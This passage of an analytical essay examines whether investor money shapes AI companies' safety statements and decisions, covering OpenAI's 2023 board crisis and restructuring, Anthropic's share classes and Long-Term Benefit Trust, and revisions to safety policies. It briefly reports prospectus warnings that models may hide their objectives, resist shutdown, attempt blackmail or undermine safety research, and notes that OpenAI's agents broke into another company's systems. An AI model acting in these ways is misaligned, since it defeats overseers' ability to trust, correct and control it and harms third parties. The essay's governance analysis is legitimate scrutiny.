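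The essay gives no count of critical and favourable papers. Abdalla and Abdalla expected dissent from the companies' view of ethics to be a minority position at workshops and conferences. Both accounts could be right, because the writers mean different things by criticism. A paper that exposes racial bias in a face-recognition system and proposes a better training method is critical by the essay's standard, but for Abdalla and Abdalla it may fit the companies' preferred view that social problems have technical solutions.

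Independence is also easy to find among philosophers, because they can write about AI without a company's computers or data and so have little to lose by offending it. Their criticism is good evidence that AI companies don't control everything academics say about them, but much weaker evidence of independence among researchers who need a company's computing power for their experiments. Even when those researchers do criticise a company, they might have been harsher without its money.

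### From drug trials to forecasts of unprecedented harm

The size of the funding effect in medicine, a ratio of 1.27, can't be carried over to AI to adjust a company's estimate of the chance of catastrophe. Drug companies want their drugs to look effective, whereas critics disagree about whether AI companies want their products to look safe or frightening. The medical evidence is also weakest on harms, the subject most relevant to AI risk. Cochrane's reviewers found only four papers that compared how sponsored and other studies reported harms. The pooled ratio was 1.37, with a confidence interval from 0.64 to 2.93, and the reviewers rated this evidence as very low quality.

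Drug trials also measure whether patients get better, and other researchers can repeat them, so a sponsor's exaggeration may eventually come to light. Forecasts of a catastrophe that has never happened get almost no such correction. Suppose a company's staff put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 5 per cent, independent researchers put it at 10 per cent, and the century passes safely. The company's staff gave that outcome a 95 per cent chance and the independent researchers gave it 90 per cent, so a hundred years of evidence would favour the company's estimate by a ratio of less than 1.06. Even a large and lasting gap between funded and unfunded forecasters would therefore not show which group was biased.

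Money could affect AI research in some of the ways it affected drug research. A developer can publish its reassuring tests and withhold the others. It can also choose a convenient comparison, such as whether its model helps a would-be attacker more than an internet search does, when the more worrying comparison is with having no help at all. The gap between results and conclusions in sponsored medical studies is another reason for concern. Forecasts of AI risk involve far more interpretation than drug trials do, which leaves more room for a slant, though the medical studies can't show how slanted the forecasts actually are.

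Researchers could apply Oostrom's method to the parts of AI risk that they can measure. The developer, a government institute and a charity-funded group could each test the same model for the same ability, such as breaking into a computer network, and register their plans beforehand. If the developer regularly found less danger than the others, differences between the models couldn't explain it. The developer might still be right, because it knows best how to get a model to perform. Agreement about what a model can do today also wouldn't settle how likely its successors are to cause a catastrophe.

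## Whether ownership rules can keep investors out of safety decisions

An accurate test of a dangerous model does little good if the people who act on the result answer to investors who want the model on sale. OpenAI and Anthropic both tried to prevent this with ownership rules. They took investors' money but let people whose job was to put the mission first choose most or all of the directors.

### The case for separating votes from profits

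Shareholders who dislike a safety delay can normally elect directors who will replace the chief executive. Mission-led companies prevent this by letting people with other duties elect the directors. Investors keep their claim on profits, which is mostly what they want.

Suppose ownership rules stop investors from replacing the chief executive. If she holds back a lucrative model, they can still complain or sell their shares, but she knows they can't remove her. She therefore also has less reason to play down the danger to please them, so the rules might protect her statements about risk from investor pressure as well as her decisions.

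Delaware's law on public benefit corporations also gives directors legal room to be cautious. Courts there will generally accept the directors' balance between profit and mission if the directors informed themselves, had no personal interest in the outcome, and reached a decision that some sensible person could approve. Shareholders can sue over the balance if they own at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, at least $2 million worth if that is less. Members of the public whom a model might harm can't sue, so the law gives them no way to insist on caution.

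The argument is convincing on voting power. But it depends on the assumptions that the electors who represent the mission would act against the company's commercial interest, and that the company could survive the reaction of its investors and staff. OpenAI's directors tested the second assumption in 2023.

### OpenAI's board and the dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In March 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary because donations wouldn't pay for the computing power it wanted. It capped the first investors' profits at 100 times what they put in, with anything above that going to the nonprofit. The cap would therefore have mattered only if OpenAI became enormously profitable.

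OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the subsidiary. Only a minority of directors could own a stake in it, and only those without one could vote when investors' interests conflicted with the nonprofit's mission. OpenAI advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft, which by 2023 had promised about $13 billion, had no seat on the board.

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave few details. Microsoft learned of the decision only minutes before the public did. On paper, the design had worked, because directors who owed nothing to investors had removed the head of one of the world's most valuable start-ups without consulting any investor.

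By Monday, Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and to Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who had resigned in protest. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned and reinstated the two men. They wrote that Microsoft had promised jobs to all who came. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, also signed the letter. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board. Only one of the four who had dismissed him kept a seat. Microsoft soon gained a non-voting observer seat, which it gave up in July 2024.

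Microsoft didn't need a vote to put pressure on OpenAI's directors, because it owned the computers OpenAI relied on and could hire OpenAI's staff. Nobody had the legal power to make the directors give in, but if they refused, they could have ended up in control of a company with hardly any employees.

Staff also had a financial reason to want Altman back. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale in doubt. But many may have signed the letter out of loyalty to Altman, because the board wouldn't explain itself, or because most of their colleagues had already signed, so the letter alone isn't enough to tell how much the money mattered.

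The evidence is mixed on whether the board dismissed Altman over safety, though people often describe the episode as investors defeating a board that was worried about it. The law firm WilmerHale, which the new board hired to investigate, concluded that the dismissal didn't arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who lost their seats, later said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The episode is therefore strong evidence that staff and a major supplier can overturn a decision that the ownership rules allow, but weaker evidence that they would do so over a dangerous model. A board that had published a specific safety reason might have kept the support of more staff.

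### What the foundation kept in 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control. It dropped the plan to end that control in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states. The restructuring it completed in October 2025 removed the cap on profits and gave investors ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the company's board.

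Under conditions set by Delaware's attorney general, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. This is stricter than the usual rule for a public benefit corporation, which has directors balance the two. The foundation's safety and security committee can demand changes to a model or stop its release. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not the company's, though he may attend the company's board meetings.

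Formally, this committee has more direct power over a release than any body at Anthropic outside management. Its independence is limited, because at the time of the restructuring every other member of the foundation's board, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. Investors may have no vote on a release, but the foundation shares their financial interest, because its stake of about a quarter of the company loses value if a delay lowers the share price.

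The attorneys general who can enforce the agreement could also relax it. Fortune (2026) quoted a sceptic who wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement, should the structure prevent a stock market listing "at a reasonable valuation". OpenAI filed preliminary papers for a listing in June 2026, but Altman said in September that the company had delayed its plans, according to NPR.

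Elon Musk, who helped found and finance OpenAI, sued it for abandoning its original mission. He lost in May 2026 because he had sued too late. The ruling didn't decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, so OpenAI can't cite it as approval of the restructuring. The case also shows how hard it is for a donor to enforce a mission that changes over several years. The donor may have little to complain about at first, but may miss the deadline by waiting for clear evidence.

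### Anthropic's five kinds of share

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 and designed a more complex structure. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed before its listing, describes five classes of common stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total on general matters | Yes |
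| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, a company that belongs to the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

Classes F and T each consist of a single share. Anthropic can issue any amount of new stock without reducing the founders' 50.1 per cent, because the F share's weight adjusts to whatever the other shareholders hold. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the prospectus's warning that Class A holders generally can't change the outcome of a vote "regardless of how they vote".

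Amazon's and Google's non-voting N shares in Anthropic generally become voting A shares when either company sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. Anthropic has also put 846.8 million N shares, about 5 per cent of the company, into its Public Benefit Fund. Because these shares carry no votes, managers cannot use the fund to increase their own voting power.

Seven co-founders decide by majority how to cast the F share's votes. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that four of them can therefore control the share, and that Benjamin Mann, whom many people call a co-founder, isn't among the seven. Dario Amodei has one vote, so the others can outvote him.

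If the founders can't reach a majority, the F share's votes generally follow the split among Class A holders. A three-to-three tie, for example after one founder has left, would therefore give the decision to the shareholders the structure was supposed to keep out. This applies only to matters that go to a shareholder vote, and releasing a model ordinarily wouldn't require one.

Each founder also owns about 240 million A shares. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, these shares were due to give each founder 1.6 per cent of the total vote after the listing. With the F share, the seven founders would control about 61 per cent if they all voted the same way.

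The founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their equity, and Lichtenberg calculates that a founder could give away 98 per cent and still have a say over the F share. This separates the founders' votes from their wealth more than most founder-control schemes do. But NPR put each founder's stake at more than $20 billion, so each would still keep over $4 billion.

Employees' E shares follow a similar idea. Mowshowitz reports that staff receive them almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity, so someone who has pledged half her stock has more say than a colleague who started with the same amount and kept it all.

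### Who elects the seven directors

Accounts differ on who elects the three directors whom the trust doesn't appoint, partly because they describe different dates. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, says that in October 2026, before the listing, common shareholders elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and holders of preferred shares, a class that investors in private companies usually receive, elected Yasmin Razavi. The Straits Times, citing a draft prospectus, reported that after the listing the A and F shareholders would elect the two Amodeis and a third director whom the company had yet to name. NPR wrote that the founders effectively control all three seats, which follows from the draft because the founders have more than half of the votes for those seats.

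Investors lose their one reserved board seat when the company goes public. Outside shareholders then have less formal power over the board than venture capitalists had while the company was private.

The trust has been slow to use its powers. The business ethicist Ewan Kingston notes that Anthropic announced a trust-appointed majority only on 14 April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan joined the board. The trust lost that majority the next month, when Jay Kreps resigned, though it kept the right to one. By 7 October it still hadn't replaced him, according to loops, and had three appointees on a board of six. Amodei, as chief executive, could break ties. Mowshowitz also calls one of the trust's four seats "trickier" than the others. If the trust couldn't fill that seat freely, it would freely choose only three of the seven directors.

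The trustees choose their own successors, so investors can't vote them out. The trust's chair is Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. The fifth seat was empty in late October. Mowshowitz thinks the group looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. Their backgrounds matter if they have to judge whether directors are right to worry about a technical result that few people understand.

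The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, but the directors they appoint may have one. Reed Hastings, the Netflix co-founder whom the trust appointed, had 9,410 shares through restricted stock units before the listing, according to Financial Express. A charitable fund he set up had also expressed interest in buying up to $300 million of shares. He wouldn't profit personally from the fund's shares, but he may well care how much it has to give away.

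### How the founders could remove the trust

When Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, it let very large majorities of shareholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. It called this a failsafe and said it was needed because the trust was experimental. That is a fair reason, since the trustees might be incompetent or reckless and nobody else can dismiss them. But shareholders could also use the rule to remove trustees who were doing their job. Fortune reported in June 2026, citing a paper that compared Anthropic with OpenAI, that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could end the arrangement. The paper still judged Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's.

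Under the rules NPR described after the listing, dissolving the trust requires the consent of all seven co-founders and a majority vote of the shareholders with voting rights. Any one founder can therefore block a dissolution, even if Amazon, Google and the public shareholders all want it. These rules protect the trust from investors better than the earlier failsafe did, but they protect it much less from the founders.

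How weak the trust is depends on which votes count. If the F share counts, the seven founders, voting together, already have their majority. If only A shares count, they hold about 22 per cent and need a little over a third of the remaining A shares. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School and Mowshowitz both say an override would likely come from an alliance between founders and employees, which suggests that the founders would need help. Anthropic had not published the trust agreement by early October, when loops urged it to, arguing that the public has an interest in knowing who governs such capable models.

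Founder control can also end. A founder leaves Founder LLC by dying, quitting Anthropic, selling too many shares or being dismissed for cause. Libnanews' *Anthropic* explains that if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic takes back the F share without payment. The Straits Times reported that the founders' successors count too, so founder control could outlast the founders' careers. Once it ends, Class A holders would elect three directors and the trust, if it still exists, would elect four. No single group would then be guaranteed a majority of shareholder votes to use against the trust.

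### A two-month delay

Suppose Anthropic has finished a new model that would raise its revenue by a tenth. A late test suggests that the model sometimes hides what it is doing, and the safety staff want two more months to investigate. At its third-quarter rate of $17 billion, Anthropic takes in about $11.3 billion in two months, so the delay would cost it roughly $1.1 billion. The company could easily afford that, since it is less than 1 per cent of the $131 billion it held in June 2026.

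Shareholders might lose much more. Anthropic is worth over $1 trillion, so a 2 per cent fall in its share price would cost them more than $20 billion on paper. They would probably worry about what a rival could do in those two months and what the test implied for later models.

If Amodei and the board want the delay, shareholders have no practical way to stop it. Amazon and Google have no votes, Class A holders don't have enough, and a lawsuit would be unlikely to succeed, let alone within two months. Amazon and Google could complain, promote a competitor's models on their cloud platforms or offer less generous terms next time. None of this would force a release, but Amodei would have to take it into account.

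Now suppose that Amodei wants to release the model and the trust's directors don't. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the trust can only elect and remove directors, not dismiss Amodei or give him orders. If all four of its appointees vote to delay the release, they win four to three. If one sides with the founders, the release goes ahead unless the trust replaces that director in time.

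An empty seat could also decide the outcome. Under the rules that loops described in October, a board of six with three trust appointees would split three to three, and Amodei would break the tie in favour of release. The trustees could prevent this by filling the seat, but through an ordinary administrative delay they could lose their main power when they needed it.

If the trust has all four seats and wins, the founders could try to dissolve it, but they would need all seven of their own votes and the shareholders' approval. Calling a shareholder meeting takes weeks, so the two months might be nearly over before anyone voted. The threat of dissolution would matter more in a longer dispute, because trustees who expected to lose their positions might give way on one model so that they could still object to the next.

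All of this depends on someone telling the directors about the test. The board doesn't run the company from day to day, and if the executives consider the result minor, the directors may never discuss it. The rules give the trust advance notice of some events, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else. They would be more useful if they also required notice of serious disagreements among the safety staff.

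Anthropic has already made one decision of this kind. In April 2026 it restricted access to its Claude Mythos model, which could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. On 9 June it released a model of the same class with extra safeguards. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told NPR that agreement between the founders and the trust had helped Anthropic to delay, but that the company had also felt it was "leading the pack" at the time. Nobody had to be overruled, and the company had no public shareholders yet. The case shows that Anthropic's leaders would sometimes give up sales for safety, but it didn't test whether the trust could make them do so.

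### Amoral drift and the replies to it

Tallarita told NPR that the founders and employees could unite against the trustees over this sort of delay and "neutralize their control rights", which would remove the formal barrier to investor influence. He also expects the share price to react when Anthropic makes a safety decision that hurts its profits, which would give investors a reason to press the company. Investors could then have an influence even with the barrier in place, because managers watch the share price.

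*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), an unsigned note in the *Harvard Law Review*, makes a broader argument about "amoral drift", a term the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales had used for the way a company can lose its ethical aims even when most of its shareholders share them. Suppose a company avoids a profitable but harmful practice, and a bidder who plans to adopt it offers shareholders a higher price for their shares. Each small shareholder may dislike the practice but sell anyway, reasoning that her few shares won't decide the outcome. If enough shareholders do the same, the bidder takes control and adopts the practice.

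The Harvard note argues that the unusual structures of OpenAI and Anthropic may not stop them from drifting towards profit, because both depend on investors and employees who benefit when profit comes first. OpenAI's directors had all the legal authority they needed in November 2023, but it was no use once the staff threatened to leave. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an older LessWrong post, draws the same lesson from OpenAI, that the people who hold power in an AI company may not be those named in its documents.

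Anthropic's structure protects it well against a takeover. No bidder can buy control on the stock market, because the F share isn't for sale there and the trust picks most of the directors. The structure protects it less well against dependence on investors. If the trust's directors dismissed Amodei and most of the staff offered to follow him to Amazon, the trust would be in much the same position as OpenAI's board was.

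Amodei answers the worry about investors by arguing that money gives a company independence. On the day of the listing, he promised that Anthropic would not bend to business or political pressure, and said that its stronger finances "only" strengthened its resolve. The promise is weak evidence, since almost any chief executive would make it. His point about finances is more convincing, because a company with a large cash reserve can ignore an angry investor more easily than one that has to keep raising money, as OpenAI does. But a cash reserve doesn't remove pressure from employees, who may want a high share price however much cash the company has.

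According to The Straits Times, Anthropic told investors that it had chosen not to build image and video generators, despite their commercial appeal, so that it could use its computing power for research and safety priorities. It also warned them that its mission might lead it to make decisions that lowered the value of their shares. Investors who bought the stock after that warning have less reason to feel cheated by a delay. The choice not to build image and video generators is weaker evidence of caution, because a company short of computing power might drop a side product for purely commercial reasons.

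OpenAI's defenders can argue that its present rules correct the weaknesses of 2023. The foundation has a committee devoted solely to safety, directors must ignore profit when they consider safety, and two attorneys general are monitoring the company. Defenders can also argue that the 2023 dismissal, made for vague reasons that nobody outside the boardroom could judge, is a poor guide to what would happen if the committee stopped one model and explained why. This is plausible, but nothing in the new rules would prevent employees from resigning en masse.

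### Founder control at Meta and SpaceX

Founders who want freedom from investors can now get it easily. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with such structures have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years on the market. These figures help explain why investors accept shares with little voting power, but they don't measure safety.

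At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg's votes protected him from some investors who wanted more caution than he did. He has long had enough votes to defeat any shareholder proposal. For years, activist shareholders raised concerns about policy at the company's annual meetings, and Meta resisted them. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, The Straits Times reported.

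SpaceX, which owns xAI, gave Musk similar power when it went public. He has warned for more than a decade that AI could destroy humanity, so a rule that lets him ignore investors might make xAI more careful. But shareholders also cannot outvote him if he decides to release a dangerous model.

Anthropic spreads this power among seven founders and gives a trust the right to elect most of the board, so one founder changing their mind matters much less there than at Meta or SpaceX. But if all seven became less worried about AI than the shareholders, the F share would keep the more cautious group out of safety decisions.

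## How companies' risk statements changed as their funding changed

Founders with majority voting control may still change what they tell the public about risk. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published safety promises and later reworded or dropped some of them, often within months of raising large sums. But both raise money so often that almost anything they publish falls close to a funding round. Competition, more capable models, politics and experience could also explain the changes.

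### OpenAI's promises and its tax filings

OpenAI announced itself in December 2015 as a nonprofit that aimed to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Donors including Musk and Altman had pledged $1 billion.

In April 2018, two months after Musk left the board, OpenAI published a Charter in which it said it feared a race to AGI without time for adequate safety precautions. It promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. In the same document, OpenAI said it expected to need substantial resources, so it already knew it would have to raise much more money when it made this promise. OpenAI can also easily avoid acting on the promise, because it decides whether a rival is close enough and careful enough to qualify.

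In 2019, OpenAI advised its first investors to treat their money as a donation and warned them that its mission came before any obligation to make a profit. At that point, investors' money had not softened OpenAI's language. But the warning would also have helped OpenAI against lawsuits from disappointed investors, so it isn't clear evidence of principle.

American nonprofits describe their mission in annual tax filings. In its filing for 2023, OpenAI still described its aim as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In its filing for 2024, it described the aim as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". Between the two filings, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from investors who could ask for their money back if it didn't restructure.

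Funding very probably explains why the words about financial return disappeared, since they no longer described a company obliged to restructure for its investors. The loss of "safely" attracted more attention but is weaker evidence of funding's influence. The new sentence is almost the same as the mission statement in the 2018 Charter, which OpenAI wrote before it had any investors, and whoever prepared the filing may simply have copied it from there.

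Altman's position on regulation has moved in both directions. In May 2023, four months after Microsoft's largest investment in OpenAI, he told a Senate committee that a federal agency should license powerful models. In May 2025 he told another committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". By then the administration had changed and the Chinese developer DeepSeek had released a model that alarmed many people in Washington, so politics and competition explain the change at least as well as funding does. NPR reported that in November 2026, while OpenAI was still looking for investors, he described a "race dynamic in the fog of war" and called for more caution. OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems that summer, which would be enough to explain why he sounded more worried.

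### Anthropic's commitment to pause

In September 2023, when Anthropic was worth about $4 billion, the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy stated that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" of more powerful models if safeguards fell behind, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay on Anthropic's plans to go public. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* calls this the only commitment in the policy that bound the company. But Anthropic had reserved the right to revise its commitments if other developers declined to match them. Its employees don't seem to have paid much attention to that clause. One critic said they had told him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast", like Ulysses.

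In October 2024 Anthropic replaced some of the numerical thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy with qualitative ones. Within a week SaferAI, an organisation that grades developers' risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9, which moved the company from "moderate" to "weak". A year later SaferAI cut the score again, to 1.7.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published on 24 February 2026, removed the commitment to pause. Anthropic would now consider a pause only if it led the field and the risk of catastrophe was material, according to the newsletter Memorandum. Anthropic also promised regular risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals it described as nonbinding.

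| Date | Anthropic's finances | Anthropic's position on slowing down |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Worth about $4 billion | Pause training if safeguards fall behind |
| October 2024 | Amazon invests a further $4 billion the next month | Some numerical thresholds become qualitative |
| February 2026 | Raises $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion | Pause only if it leads and the risk is material |
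| May and June 2026 | Raises $65 billion at $965 billion, then files draft listing papers | The world should keep the option to slow or pause |
| October 2026 | Publishes its prospectus | Discloses that it delayed one training run by over a month |
| November 2026 | Raises $107.3 billion | Amodei promises to take as long as necessary, then announces a delay of at least six weeks |

*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* points out that every step in the weakening happened at a higher valuation. But Anthropic's valuation had risen at every funding round, so stricter revisions would also have coincided with higher valuations. A later revision, version 3.2, was stricter in a different respect. It lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust demand an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports and approve the reviewers.

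Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, blamed competition, telling Time that it no longer made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The research group GovAI largely agreed. It thought an honest constraint was better than a promise nobody would keep, but warned that companies that had copied Anthropic's policy might now weaken their own policies too.

If Kaplan's explanation is right, Anthropic should be more willing to slow down when it is ahead. This fits its decision later in 2026 to hold back Claude Mythos when it believed it was leading. But the effects of competition and funding are hard to separate, because rivals need investors' money to advance quickly and Anthropic needs it to keep up.

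New capabilities might explain the timing even without further investment. A promise to stop at a dangerous threshold required almost no sacrifice in 2023, when models were far below it, but requires a large one once they are close. On this account, any developer, however funded, would be tempted to weaken such a promise just before it took effect. GovAI's point is that Anthropic learned the promise wouldn't work in practice, but a company in this position would say the same whether it had learned this or had become unwilling to keep the promise.

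The order of events is weak evidence against investor pressure. Anthropic announced the $30 billion on 12 February, twelve days before it dropped the commitment, so investors were willing to put in money while it was still in force. They may have expected Anthropic to drop it. On a prediction market, the probability that Anthropic would ever pause fell from about a third, when the policy was new, to about 2 per cent by the summer of 2026.

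### The memo on Gulf money

In one case, a chief executive told his staff that money had changed the company's position. Anthropic had ruled out Saudi investment in 2024, but in July 2025 WIRED published a message in which Amodei told employees that the company would seek money from the Gulf states. He admitted that this would probably enrich dictators, but wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. He estimated that the region had $100 billion or more to invest, and thought that Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without Gulf investment.

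Qatar's sovereign wealth fund invested in Anthropic's next funding round that September, and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX helped lead the February 2026 round.

The memo is good evidence that a need for capital changed what Anthropic was prepared to do, but it doesn't show that Amodei's beliefs changed. He still thought the investors were objectionable, worried that they would gain influence, and wanted to limit them to a purely financial stake. The memo also doesn't show that a funder persuaded him of anything, since the money he wanted hadn't arrived. He said he needed it because of competition. Without the leak, outsiders would have known only that Anthropic had a new investor.

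### What Anthropic told investors

Six weeks before Anthropic published its prospectus, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question of how the company's lawyers would word a warning about the end of civilisation. That warning is one of many in the published prospectus. Risks take up 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's prospectus, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

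Anthropic wrote that sufficiently advanced AI "could pose catastrophic or existential risks to society if not developed and deployed responsibly". It attributed such warnings to researchers and policymakers, according to the Greek site Newsbeast, which drew on Politico. But *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company also acknowledged that the concern exists "within our organization". Anthropic regularly has to judge whether a model is safe enough to release, and it told investors that it might judge wrongly. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, it also warned that the rest of the industry might not adopt similar precautions, which would leave risks that Anthropic's own precautions can't remove.

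Anthropic was much more specific about losing control of its models. It disclosed that they do a growing share of its coding and research, including safety research. A misaligned model (one that pursues aims its developers didn't intend) could therefore undermine that work or introduce flaws into later models. Nolan also quotes a warning that models have become better at hiding their objectives, so Anthropic's ability to measure their alignment "may decline". According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the company told investors that models could "resist shutdown" and try blackmail.

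Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's prospectus plays the danger down, and he complains that it mentions existential risk only "in the passive voice". His complaint is accurate for the passages on extinction, which describe AI in general as possibly dangerous if somebody is irresponsible, but less accurate for the rest. In the summary of risks, Anthropic wrote that "our AI models may behave in unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways", as quoted in International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

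American law requires companies to disclose the risks of investing in them, and a company that has described a danger is harder to sue for hiding it, so lawyers list as many risks as they can. Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies stock market listings, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) describes Anthropic's filing as more extravagant than most but "a fair example of the genre". The length of the filing's risk section and phrases such as "no assurance" are therefore poor evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe.

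The State of AI, a news site, draws a more favourable conclusion from the same law. It argues that for years Anthropic could discuss existential risk with little consequence, and even attract customers and staff by doing so, whereas in a prospectus it is legally liable for what it tells prospective investors. This is partly right, but companies are mostly held liable for warning too little. Overstating a danger carries less legal risk, so a warning in a prospectus is weak evidence that the company isn't exaggerating.

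The legal explanation also doesn't easily fit Mowshowitz's charge that Anthropic understates the danger, because lawyers who want protection should want the danger to sound worse. Extinction may be an exception because, unlike a data breach or a lethal accident, it would leave no shareholders to sue. A lawyer thinking only about liability would write long, specific warnings about harms people survive and a short, conditional one about extinction. This is roughly what Anthropic published, but a company that wanted to reassure investors would probably have written the same thing.

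The warnings quoted from the prospectus are less specific than Amodei's statements elsewhere. Nolan reports that Amodei has put the probability of AI destroying humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent. In September 2026, a month before the filing, Amodei warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents capable of taking over the internet. The quoted warnings give no probabilities or dates. They say only that something "could" happen, which would be true whether the chance was one in four or one in a million. So Mowshowitz is probably right that investors got a milder account than Amodei's audiences do, though this may be only because securities lawyers dislike speculative numbers in any filing.

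Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic wouldn't slow down alone. It would accept outside evaluators, but the rest of what Amodei calls "pacing the frontier" had to apply to the whole industry. Anthropic also told investors that its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of less careful rivals, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

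Yet in the same document Anthropic disclosed that it had already delayed training a frontier model by more than a month to protect its technology from theft. Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026) notes that the company didn't say when this happened or which model was affected, but warned that such interruptions could delay revenue.

### Safety decisions that cost money

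Version 3.0 of the policy had an exception for a company that had fallen behind, but Amodei's promise at the listing to take as long as necessary did not. Eleven days later, on 30 November 2026, he announced that Anthropic would start training its next model in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic had raised its own standards for security and alignment. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reported that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to this work. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reported that it had also postponed the general release of some advanced models and restricted its own use of another.

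This may be the delay that Anthropic had already disclosed in the prospectus. If so, Anthropic decided on it before it had public shareholders, and they bought the stock knowing that there had been a delay of this kind. The delay would then be weaker evidence that Anthropic can resist pressure from the stock market.

Anthropic hasn't published what the delay will cost. Its purchase commitments and leases for the coming year average roughly $8.2 billion every six weeks, but the delay will cost far less than that because most of the computers will still serve customers or run smaller experiments. The lost sales might matter more. Yeni Şafak reports that models less than six months old brought in over 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter, so a late model misses some of its best weeks of sales. But Anthropic had announced new versions of two models on 9 November and had plenty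 to sell. Better protection against theft is also worth paying for on commercial grounds alone.

Shareholders don't seem to have minded. Anthropic's shares were up 8 per cent at $99, according to Financial Times figures that HuffPost Greece reported with the news. The company is worth over $1 trillion, so that is a gain of at least $70 billion. Something else may have moved the price, but people who fear market pressure would have predicted a fall.

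Amodei said Anthropic would wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). A second delay, especially after a rival's release or a fall in the share price, would be much better evidence that Anthropic's promise binds it.

Anthropic refused to let the American military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a risk to the defence supply chain. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, Anthropic lost a $200 million contract and told a court that billions of dollars of revenue were at risk that year. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the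 designation in September, and Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

Investors tolerated this too. Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion to $965 billion within about three months of the refusal. According to the essay, the market rewards visible safety commitments, because a public quarrel with the Pentagon makes customers trust the company, while nobody pays extra for a promise about training that most customers have never read. This explanation fits Anthropic's actions in February 2026 quite well, when it kept the visible commitment and dropped the obscure one. But investors could equally have been responding to growing sales.

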